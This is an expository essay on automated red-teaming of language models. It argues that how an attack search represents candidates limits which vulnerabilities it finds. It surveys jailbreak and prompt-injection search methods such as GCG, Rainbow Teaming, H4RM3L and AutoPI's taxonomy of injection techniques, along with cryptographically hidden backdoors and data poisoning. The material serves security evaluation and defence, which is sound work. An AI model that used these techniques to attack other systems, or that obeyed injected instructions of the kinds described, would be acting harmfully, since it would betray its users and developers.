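# How an attack search's representation limits which vulnerabilities it can find

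## What an attack search is and the four forms it can take

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find its faults before someone else does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. With a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the tester mostly looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, for example by explaining how to build a weapon or by forwarding someone's private files because of instructions in an email.

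People still do much of the search for attacks by hand. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), human exercises take a long time to design and run, and they yield too few examples to train a more robust model. OpenAI therefore trained a language model, GPT-Red, to attack by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios it had not trained on, while human red-teamers found one in 13% of the same scenarios.

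Even a fast machine cannot try every possible input. Models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. That allows $128{,}000^{20}$, or roughly $10^{102}$, different strings of only 20 tokens, and the same models handle sequences of a million. By comparison, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known automated attack, makes 256,000 tries at a 20-token suffix, in 500 steps of 512 queries each, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the $10^{102}$ strings are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to try them all. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) call the space of possible injected instructions "far too large to enumerate" and add that the ones that work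 are unevenly distributed within it.

So a red-teamer has to sample attacks and choose how to sample them. An attack search is any procedure that proposes candidate attacks on a model, scores them and keeps the best.

### From text to activations

An attacker can intervene at several points between the typed text and the model's answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps from text to answer in a transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

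A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. Vocabulary sizes vary widely. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The model then looks up each number in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary token. The row for the token at position $i$ is its embedding, a list of $d$ numbers written $x_i^0$.

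From there the embeddings pass through $L$ layers, and each layer adds something to them. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $l$ computes

$$x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l\big(X_{\le i}^{l-1}\big), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} + \mathrm{FFN}^l\big(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}\big).$$

The first term added, attention, brings in information from position $i$ and the positions before it ($X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stacks their vectors). The second, a feed-forward network, transforms each position on its own. The intermediate vectors $x_i^l$ are the model's activations. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by another matrix, $W_U$, to get one score per vocabulary entry, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

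$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(x_n^L W_U\big).$$

It draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model has $d = 4{,}096$ and $L = 43$, and the larger has $d = 7{,}168$ and $L = 61$.

Everything before the embedding table is a choice from a finite list, with nothing halfway between token 500 and token 501. The table turns these choices into lists of real numbers, and from there on an experimenter with access to the model can change those numbers by any amount. Only $|\mathcal{V}|$ points in the $d$-dimensional space are token embeddings.

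The path also explains why so many attacks work. A deployed model receives a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, and often documents or tool outputs. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, stress that all of these arrive as one stream of tokens. Labels mark who wrote each part, but the architecture does not keep the parts separate. The model has to learn from training which parts to obey, and it can get this wrong.

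### Kinds of attack, and training against them

In a jailbreak, the user of a model gets around the restrictions its developer put on its outputs. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will process for the user, such as a web page or an email. Damianakis and Psounis write the model's context as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user message, and $d$ (not the embedding size) is the data segments that the model should treat as inert. The attacker places a text $x$ in one of these segments, and succeeds if the model takes $x$ as an instruction and violates the intent of $s$ or $u$. Papers disagree on how the two terms relate. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the attacks by who is working against whom, the user against the designer or an outsider against the user, while Zoppi Serpa and colleagues count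 jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection.

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour someone has planted in the model that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, since users would otherwise grow suspicious. Its rarity also makes a tester unlikely to find it by accident.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against itself until it behaves well under them. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 this way on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are sent in the user's own message. That figure covers only the attacks that GPT-Red writes. An attack that a search cannot represent never reaches the training data, so the trained model may remain vulnerable to it.

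### Space, goal and operation

A harmless game makes the parts of a search easy to see. A developer puts a codeword in the system prompt and tells the model never to reveal it, and an attacker tries to extract it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams first built defences and then attacked each other's. The attackers extracted the secret in only 5,461 of 137,063 chats, about 4%, but they broke each of the 44 accepted defences at least once. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues later used an AI agent, steered by a human, to attack 363 models that each guarded a random string of 16 characters, and it extracted the string from 296 of them.

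Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, a survey of 129 papers on red-teaming, treat automated attacks as search problems and split each one into three components:

- The state space is the set of everything the search could propose. In the codeword game it might be all English messages under 100 words, or all strings of 20 tokens to append to a fixed question.
- The search goal is what the search tests for, such as the codeword appearing in the reply.
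- The search operation is how the search gets from one candidate to the next. It might ask a language model for a rewrite, splice two earlier attempts together, or swap a single token.

The goal of an attack search is harder to define than it appears from the game. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted a success only when the exact string appeared in a reply. In the 2024 contest, the attacker had to submit a correct guess, so a reply that spelled out the secret one character per line and noted which letters were capitals worked just as well as the exact string. Many searches replace the real goal with a proxy that takes less computation or is easier to improve step by step. Several methods in the survey look for a suffix that makes the model open its reply with an agreeable phrase like "Sure, here is", on the expectation that it will then go on to comply with the request.

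Lin and colleagues recommend separating the three components partly because a designer can then change one without changing the others, for example by keeping an operation and giving it a new goal. The components also fit the four-step loop that Nasr and colleagues find in most adaptive attacks, which is to propose, score, select and update. Proposing draws from the space, scoring applies the goal, and selecting and updating belong to the operation.

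The survey sorts state spaces into whole prompts and suffixes. These categories describe which part of the input a search can change, but not its representation, which is the form in which it writes those changes. The inputs or internal states that a representation can express make up its reachable set. A search cannot find a failure outside that set, however long it runs. This is a different problem from running out of tries or scoring a successful attack as a failure.

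### Access and budget

Two factors outside the search also affect what it finds, and the first is the attacker's access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, can watch its internal states and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in any input number would change the output. A black-box attacker with logits can only send inputs and receive the reply, along with the model's scores for the possible next tokens. At the third level, the attacker sees only the generated text.

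Access to the model limits the choice of representation, since editing activations requires access to the model's internals. But attackers with different levels of access can search the same representation. GCG needs gradients to choose its tokens, but the survey also lists a suffix search that uses a genetic algorithm, which creates new candidates from the better old ones and can work from outputs alone.

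The other is the budget. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a large amount of computation because they want to know whether a defence holds, not how much effort it takes to break. Damianakis and Psounis cap theirs at 133 attempts per scenario in the version of their method that uses the least compute, and at 529 in the full version. Each attempt is a complete run of an AI agent that reads documents and calls tools, so comparing these counts with GCG's 256,000 queries is misleading. Damianakis and Psounis therefore make their main comparison at equal compute.

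### One codeword, four kinds of candidate

Suppose the codeword is "marigold" and the attacker can write the user's message. Attack searches commonly use four representations, and a single candidate looks quite different in each.

In a component search, a candidate is a selection from a list of known techniques, which then fills a template. In an attack on the codeword, the candidate could be the triple (claim to be the developer, write in French, ask for the answer as a table). The search handles only these labels, and a separate step turns them into a message before tokenization. Damianakis and Psounis choose one entry at a time from a list of 132, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes. If the entry is "status or error message", a language model writes one line, styled as a system notice, that states the attacker's demand.

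In a free-form search, the candidate is the message itself, and a language model writes it as ordinary text. One candidate might be a request for a bedtime story in which a gatekeeper lets the hero through only on hearing the codeword. If the target model refuses, the attacking model uses that refusal to write another candidate, which might be a variation on the story or a fake bug report. The search doesn't draw on a list of techniques. GPT-Red works this way.

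A token search works one step further along the path, on the token numbers. The attacker might leave a plain request for the codeword unchanged and append 20 positions, each of which can hold any entry in the vocabulary. A candidate is a row of 20 numbers, and changing the seventh from 4,012 to 90,377 gives another candidate. The decoded string doesn't have to make sense in any language, though some methods penalize improbable text to make it more readable. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for each position, then tests them on the model.

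An activation search leaves the text alone. The user's message can be the bare question "What is the codeword?", and the candidate is an array of numbers $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the model's vectors while it processes the question:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\,l} = x_i^{l} + \delta_i .$$

The change applies to the embeddings when $l = 0$ and to activations deeper in the network when $l$ is larger. If the system prompt and question together have 30 tokens and each vector has 4,096 entries, a candidate that covers every position at one layer contains 122,880 numbers. The attacker can change each number by a tiny amount, using gradients to choose the direction. Nobody could type the result into a chat window, and there may be no text that would produce it.

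## Three ways a search can miss a failure

If an attack search against the codeword model finds nothing, the model may be sound, or the search may have missed a failure. It may have had no way to express an attack that triggers the failure, never tried one it could express, or triggered the failure without counting it. These three misses give the same empty result, but each needs a different repair.

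### The reachable set as the image of a map

Write $Z$ for the set of candidates in some representation and $X$ for the set of all inputs the model accepts. Every text-based search has a rule $\rho : Z \to X$ that turns a candidate into an input, such as the template that a component search fills. The reachable set is the image of the rule:

$$R = \rho(Z) = \{\rho(z) : z \in Z\}.$$

The inputs a search can reach depend on its rule for turning candidates into inputs as well as on the candidates. If a token search appends its tokens to a fixed English request, every input it can reach starts with that request, so it can't find a failure that needs a French opening, whichever tokens it picks.

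When a language model writes the text, the rule is random, and $R$ contains every message the model could produce. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle the model can produce any string, including 20 tokens of gibberish. Strictly by the definition, a free-form search therefore has almost no structural misses, but it has practical ones, because some strings are so improbable that no real budget would reach them.

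An activation search explores the model's internal states. Let $h_l(x)$ be the state that input $x$ produces at layer $l$. A text search that can reach the inputs $R$ can then reach the states $h_l(R)$. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that the maps between layers don't usually cover the whole space, so some states come from no input. An activation search can reach those states too. This lets it set off failures whose triggers nobody has found, but it may also find a "failure" that no user could cause.

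### Telling the misses apart

Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the model actually misbehaves. A search with budget $B$ tries the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_B$, and its scoring rule $s$ gives 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Any failure $x \in F$ that the search misses fits one row of this table.

| Miss | Condition | What could cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | $x \notin R$ | A different representation |
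| Practical | $x \in R$, but $x$ is not among $x_1, \dots, x_B$ | More budget, or better guidance |
| Scoring | $x$ is among $x_1, \dots, x_B$, but $s(x) = 0$ | A better scoring rule |

If a failure lies outside $R$ and the scoring rule would also fail to detect it, a new representation that includes the failure turns a structural miss into a scoring miss, so the scoring rule has to change too.

If a judge only gives the final verdict, improving it fixes only scoring misses. Many searches also use a score to decide what to try next. Damianakis and Psounis separate the two jobs. The benchmark's checker, usually a program that inspects the agent's environment or tool calls, decides whether an attack worked, while a language model comments on failed attempts so that the search can rework them. An error in the checker produces a scoring miss, while bad comments misdirect the search and produce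 practical misses.

To tell the three cases apart, the experimenter needs a known failure, either found by another method or planted. The experimenter sends it to the model to see whether the scoring rule counts it, then checks whether any candidate maps to it. For a token search, the second check just means tokenizing the text and counting positions. If the failure passes both checks, the miss was practical. Without a known failure, the only test is to rerun the search with a larger budget. Finding a failure then shows that the earlier miss was practical, but finding nothing doesn't rule out any of the three cases.

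Real cases can still be ambiguous. Three techniques on Damianakis and Psounis's list, including emotional appeal, never worked for their search but did work for a rival method. This looks like a practical miss, since the search had those techniques available. But it puts only one listed technique into each injection, while the rival methods often combine several, so it may have been unable to produce the particular texts that worked. It also stops work on a scenario at the first success, so it may never have tried the right technique.

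### An untested class can only flatter the model

Red-teamers rarely know $F$, so they report how often the model survives. Damianakis and Psounis use a short inequality to show how omitted techniques distort that number. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a set of classes of attack technique, and let $r_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the model survives a best-effort attacker who may use only class $c$. An evaluation that tests only the classes in $S \subset \mathcal{C}$ measures the left-hand side of

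$$\min_{c \in S} r_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} r_c .$$

To see why, let $c^*$ be the class with the lowest survival rate in $\mathcal{C}$. Every class in $S$ has $r_c \ge r_{c^*}$, so the left side is at least as large as the right, and the two are equal if $S$ contains $c^*$. With survival rates of 90%, 80% and 40%, someone who tests only the first two classes reports a worst case of 80%, but the true worst case is 40%.

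Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which rewording one data-leak attack raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to as much as 100%. They also report that the usual benchmarks for AI agent defences cover only two to four of their six classes.

Even the right-hand side can overestimate the model's survival. A real attacker can use one class in one scenario and another in the next, so the model's true survival is the share of scenarios in which every class fails, which is at most $\min_c r_c$. If one class breaks half the scenarios and a second class breaks the other half, survival is 50% against either class alone but zero against an attacker who uses both. The list of classes is also provisional. The same two researchers, who set out the taxonomy in *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), plan to keep revising it, "classes included".

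The inequality assumes a best-effort attacker in each class, but real searches fall short of that. Their practical misses and scoring misses both raise the measured survival rate further. Only the opposite scoring error, counting a harmless reply as a successful attack, makes a model look weaker than it is.

### How much of the space a budget covers

The obvious remedy for structural misses is a representation that can express more. But the reachable set can grow very quickly, as with the $1.4 \times 10^{102}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. A component search that picks an ordered triple from 132 listed techniques, with repeats allowed, has only

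$$132^3 = 2{,}299{,}968$$

candidates. A search that scores 256,000 different candidates covers 11% of the triples. If the order of the three techniques makes no difference and repeats are out, there are only 374,660 combinations, and the same budget covers 68% of them. Of the token strings it covers about $2 \times 10^{-97}$.

A search that covers a triple has tried only one of the many messages a language model could write from those three labels. With the 529 attempts per scenario that Damianakis and Psounis allow, a search over triples would cover only 0.02% of them.

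### Whether a larger set just moves the problem

These counts suggest that enlarging the reachable set turns some structural misses into practical ones. Enlarging the set never adds a structural miss, because if $R'$ contains $R$, every failure outside $R'$ was already outside $R$. However, the search may or may not find the failures that become reachable.

Sam, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search*, prove a result that supports the other half on average. They take a finite search space $\Omega$, a target set $T$ of $k$ elements, and a fixed source of information that guides the search. Then, among all possible target sets of size $k$, the share that the search hits with probability at least $q$ per try is at most

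$$\frac{k/|\Omega|}{q}.$$

The chance of hitting $T$ on a try is the sum of the probabilities the search assigns to the elements of $T$. The average of this chance over all target sets of size $k$ is $k/|\Omega|$. At most a fraction $(k/|\Omega|)/q$ of the sets can therefore have a chance of $q$ or higher, because a larger fraction would by itself push the average above $k/|\Omega|$.

The bound extends to a whole run, because the chance of at least one hit in $B$ tries is at most $B$ times the average chance per try. So the share of target sets that a run finds with probability at least $q$ is at most $Bk/(q|\Omega|)$. With a single failing candidate, 256,000 tries and $q = 1/2$, that share is at most 22% for the triples and about $4 \times 10^{-97}$ for the token strings.

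The theorem keeps the search's information fixed while the target set varies, so it describes a search whose information is unrelated to where the failures are. The result is therefore not a law about attack searches in general.

​ A gradient comes from the model under attack, and so it can carry information about that model's failures.

Failures also aren't scattered at random. *SoK: PIAtlas* describes the space of injections as "unbounded but not structureless", and Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that the working ones lie in regions, one for each technique. A random search's chance of finding a failure depends on how common failures are in the set, not on the set's size. If they make up a share $p$ of the set, $B$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^B$. For $p = 1/100{,}000$ and 256,000 draws, that is about 8%, whether the set has a million members or $10^{102}$. Enlarging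 the set therefore hurts a random search if failures are less common in the new part than in the old, and helps if they are more common.

Some evidence suggests that broad searches miss failures that narrower ones find. Damianakis and Psounis quote Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker was restricted to turn injection, a technique that imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could probably have written turn injections too, in which case it missed many failures it could have found. This risk is common when a search covers a larger set of attacks, but good guidance can reduce it, and a designer can limit the loss by giving part of the budget to narrow searches.

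### Inputs an adversary can describe but not produce

Even a guided search can miss a failure if it can't construct the input that triggers it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Checking a proposed factor takes one division, but no one is publicly known to have found one. An adversary could therefore understand the model perfectly and still be unable to write the input that triggers the failure. The model might encounter that input years later, once someone publishes the factors.

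Whether this miss is structural or practical depends on the representation. A factor has about 309 digits, so if a token holds at most three digits, writing the factor takes about 103 tokens. A search with 20 free positions and no digits elsewhere cannot write it, so the miss is structural. With 103 free positions, the miss is practical, because trying every string would eventually work but would take more computation than anyone has.

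Christiano's answer was to relax the adversary's task. Instead of an input, the adversary may supply a description of one, which he calls a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger treats a pseudo-input as a condition $\alpha$ that an input either meets or doesn't. Training then penalizes the model by

$$P\big(\alpha(x)\big) \cdot P\big(\text{unacceptable behaviour on } x \mid \alpha(x)\big),$$

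where $x$ is an input the model might meet in deployment. The first factor is the chance that the described situation arises, and the second is the chance that the model then behaves unacceptably. A more capable overseer, built by amplifying the model itself, would estimate both.

The product equals the probability that an input both fits the description and causes the bad behaviour. It cannot exceed the total probability of bad behaviour, and it equals that total when the description covers every failure. The description "any input" covers every failure, but then the overseer has to estimate the model's overall failure rate, which was the original problem. A useful description has to be narrow enough for the overseer to judge.

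Descriptions therefore replace a search problem with a scoring problem. The overseer can't run the model on a description, so it has to infer how the model would behave from its understanding of the model, which is why Hubinger relies heavily on progress in transparency. The overseer may not even know whether a matching input exists. For example, the trigger could be any text whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Cryptographers expect such texts to exist, but nobody has proved it. Christiano also wanted to forbid descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could be safe against a description that assumes its failure. Hubinger's first factor instead gives little weight to situations that are unlikely to arise.

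Christiano suggested another relaxation that lets the adversary control some of the model's internal computation. If the model represents "the factors are present" in one place, an activation search could turn on that representation without factoring anything. The adversary's control must be limited too, since with enough of it the adversary can make any model misbehave. The search could still miss the failure if the model spreads the check across its computation so that no small change imitates a correct factor.

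### Backdoors behind a digital signature

The RSA example is hypothetical, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a backdoor with the same property. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The firm wants to be able to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few unimportant digits in the application.

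The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme. The holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can forge a signature for a new message, even given many valid ones. The firm builds the checking procedure into the network alongside the original classifier, and the network treats each application as a message followed by a possible signature. On ordinary applications the check fails, and the network returns the classifier's answer. If the signature is valid, the backdoor sets the answer instead. To trigger the backdoor, the firm signs the application and writes the signature into the unimportant digits.

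Finding an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree amounts to forging a signature. So if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient search can find even one such input without the secret key, even with access to all the weights. This is a practical miss, because the triggers are ordinary inputs that an exhaustive search would find. Changing the representation doesn't help, because the result applies to every efficient search that has to output an input, whether it works with techniques, free text or tokens.

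An activation search doesn't have to output an input, so it might expose this backdoor without a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check in this construction, and someone with the weights might find it and force its result to "valid". Their second construction prevents this for some simple networks with one hidden layer. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer's weights, and under standard assumptions about hard problems, no efficient test can tell the result from an honestly trained network. Those assumptions also rule out an efficient activation search that succeeds noticeably more often on the backdoored network, because it would be such a test. However, the trigger in this second construction is the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can reuse it.

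Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network to give the same outputs but have a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. They also offer a partial defence that doesn't require finding the trigger. The user adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers, which cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change.

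Those results concern classifiers. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano and colleagues examine how far the problem extends by studying attackers whose strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computation, defending against these attackers is exactly as hard as learning the class of functions the model belongs to. With limited computation, defense is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible once the class is rich enough that a function's workings can be hidden.

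How the attacker installs the backdoor also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of its training data. A rule $V$ decides which inputs are triggers. If training on $m$ labelled examples produces a model that reacts to the triggers, the training procedure has learned $V$ from those examples. A defender with $m$ labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn $V$ too. If $V$ is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

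Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the rule a cryptographically hard problem, both stayed at chance. The argument does not cover an attacker who can write the weights directly, as in a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that Kaneko cites.

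The defender in Kaneko's proof starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which a red-teamer may not have, so the result is less reassuring for red-teaming than it sounds. Kaneko states that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor or eliciting a single trigger. Suppose the trigger is one fixed string of 20 random tokens. The rule "contains this string" is easy to learn from examples. But if a searcher has no examples, sees only the model's replies, and gets no reaction to a partial match, they have to guess among $10^{102}$ strings.

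## Searching over listed techniques

A component search starts from techniques that people already know. Its designer lists them in an alphabet $A$, with entries such as "claim to be the developer" or "write in French". A combination rule fixes the set $C$ of allowed selections from $A$, which could be single techniques, unordered triples or sequences of any length. A renderer $\rho$ turns a selection $c \in C$ and the attacker's request $g$ into a message $\rho(c, g)$. The search keeps $g$ fixed and looks for selections whose messages succeed.

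How much this form rules out depends on the renderer. If the renderer is a fixed template or code, each selection gives one message, and any message that no selection gives is a structural miss. If the renderer is a language model, it can in principle produce almost any string, just as in a free-form search. The alphabet then only makes the listed techniques more likely, and an unlisted one appears when the model departs from its instructions.

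### A grid and a programming language

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) arranges jailbreaks in a grid of 10 risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, by 10 attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. Each cell holds one prompt. At every step, the search draws a prompt from the grid and picks another cell for a rewritten version, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt once to fit the new cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style. The target model answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The cell then keeps whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer.

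After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. But a full grid may not hold 100 different attacks, because the search files each prompt under the cell it was meant for without checking that it fits. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discard rewrites that are too similar to the prompt they came from. Without that filter, 99% of the prompts worked, but a measure of word overlap between them rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused strong prompts in many cells.

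They also trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts they had found. The success rate fell from 92% to 0.3% on 300 held-out prompts from the same kind of search, but rose to 39% when they ran a new search against the trained model. The new search used the same 100 cells, so the test on held-out prompts had missed many failures within those cells.

Later papers also used grids of this kind. *RainbowPlus* (2025) kept the listed risks and styles, and *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a grid of 10 risks by 12 styles to produce 120 training prompts in each run.

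Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *H4RM3L*, replaced the grid with a small programming language. Each technique is a function that takes a string and returns a string, for example by encoding it in Base64 or wrapping it in a role play. An attack is a program $p$ that chains such functions, and its score is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{I}}\big[H\big(x, M(p(x))\big)\big],$$

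where $\mathcal{I}$ is a distribution of forbidden requests, $M$ is the target model, and $H$ is 1 if a judge finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise.

In each round, a language model sees 15 example programs and writes 20 new ones, and the search tries each valid one on five requests. Programs that beat the average join the pool of examples. One version picks the examples using random draws from a Beta distribution. For a program with measured success $s$, the draw in round $t$ has mean $s$ and variance $s(1-s)/(\lambda t + 1)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. Early draws vary widely, so weak programs are sometimes picked, while later draws favour the most successful programs.

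Two of the functions are generic. One adds any prefix or suffix, and the other runs any Python code the search writes. The language can therefore express every string transformation, which by definition leaves no structural misses. Yet success rates dropped sharply when Doumbouya and colleagues expressed attacks through these two functions alone. The named techniques add few attacks that the search couldn't already express, so they help by guiding it to attacks it would otherwise fail to find.

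The full system produced 15,891 new attacks, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of 40% or more. Those estimates are rough. The judge flagged 76% of the responses that human annotators had labeled harmful, so it probably missed some working attacks.

Newer component searches focus more on combining techniques. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) took 14 families of techniques from published attacks and used a language model to merge attacks from different families. It reports success on every behaviour tested across 36 models, with a median of 24 queries. However, the same judge is used to measure success, guide the search and determine when to stop, so if it misclassifies a harmless reply as harmful, the search ends and the reply is counted as a success.

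### The 132 entries of AutoPI

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, a search for prompt injections, on a longer list of techniques from PIAtlas, their taxonomy in *SoK*. They derived the taxonomy's top level from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction it finds in its context. In this account, the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against its other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within its situation, and chooses a form of response. Each step depends on a different part of the injected text, which an attacker can change without changing the request, and each part corresponds to one top-level class.

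| Class | What the attacker changes | Example of a technique | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Making the request a step in the user's task | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | A counterfeit tool result | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | Encoding | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim of authority | 7 | 32 |
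| Scenario framing | The situation | Fiction | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding a refusal | 3 | 18 |

Sub-techniques are the specific forms a technique takes in practice. The published list has 131, and AutoPI adds one for meaningless strings, a technique that previously had none.

AutoPI searches each scenario separately. In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat agents, a scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. AutoPI works through three phases for each scenario, stopping by default at the first success.

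1. **Initialization.** It tries one ready-made injection, the seed. AgentDojo supplies a seed that presents the attacker's goal as an important note from the user.
2. **Exploration.** A language model, the generator, writes one short line for each of the 132 sub-techniques. It sees the definition, an example, the user's task, the attacker's goal and the document in which the line will sit. Most of structural spoofing comes first, and obfuscation comes near the end.
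3. **Exploitation.** For each line that failed, a judge model picks a reason from a fixed set, such as "ignored as data", and adds a sentence of explanation. The generator then writes up to three variants that keep the same sub-technique but take a different angle.

That makes at most $1 + 132 + 3 \times 132 = 529$ attempts. Users can also reorder the phases or leave some out. Damianakis and Psounis tested a second strategy that skips the list and only reworks the seed, up to 600 times.

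### Coverage against success rate

The experiment compared AutoPI with three attackers designed for a high success rate. PIMiner builds a library of strategies by attacking a training target, then reuses the library. CtH ("Climbing the Hill") trains a language model by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. AutoDojo has a language model repeatedly improve injections, without training. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weights model.

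| Attacker | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Sub-techniques that worked (of 132) | Success rate, all scenarios | Success rate, without the workspace suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 5 | 5 | 10.4% | 24.6% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| CtH | 21 | 38 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | not run | 62.2% |
| AutoPI, full list | 31 | 78 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AutoPI, seed only | 20 | 35 | 68.2% | 86.9% |

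In the runs used to measure success rates, each attacker used no more compute than the full AutoPI run, including training, except AutoDojo, which used about three times its allotted compute. The coverage figures come from longer runs that favour the three rivals, but AutoPI's full sweep still covered 91% of the techniques, and no rival covered more than 65%.

Every technique on the list broke this target at least once. The rivals together made 28 techniques work, including three that never worked for AutoPI, and the other six worked only for AutoPI. The gaps in each rival's coverage therefore don't show that the model resists the missing techniques. CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, but more than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. A developer who trained a model only on those injections would have little reason to expect it to resist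 an instruction hidden in a fictional frame.

AutoPI has a built-in advantage here, because the same taxonomy generates its attacks and measures their variety. Coverage also grows with the number of successes, so Damianakis and Psounis drew 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI's lead shrank, but it still covered 22.9 techniques on average against PIMiner's 20.4. The researchers also used two text-embedding models to measure how far apart the injections lie, which doesn't depend on the taxonomy. Over all scenarios, PIMiner tied with AutoPI on one model and beat it on the other. AutoPI led on both only after the researchers removed the scenarios that the seed already breaks. AutoPI's wider coverage looks real, but part of its size comes from measuring it with the taxonomy.

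The two AutoPI strategies show the tradeoff between success rate and coverage most clearly, since they use the same generator and judge and differ mainly in whether they sweep the list of techniques. At 529 attempts, reworking the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while the full sweep broke 42.9% using 31. The seed strategy had found all 20 of its techniques by attempt 100, and 99% of its successes kept a technique from the seed. ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, showed the same tradeoff.

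This trade depends on having a good seed. AgentDojo's seed broke none of the 41 scenarios in another benchmark, IPI Arena, where the sweep broke 14 and reworking the seed broke 12. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model, the full sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios and covered nine techniques, while CtH broke 5 and covered seven. With so few successes, the ranking could easily change in another run.

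### What the list leaves out

An unlisted technique can reach the target only by accident, which does happen when a language model is the renderer. In 73% of the scenarios that AutoPI's sweep broke, the successful line showed the sub-technique that the generator had been asked for. Some of the other successful lines may have used a trick missing from the list. But the search has no label for such a trick, so it cannot reuse the trick in the next scenario or ask for a variant.

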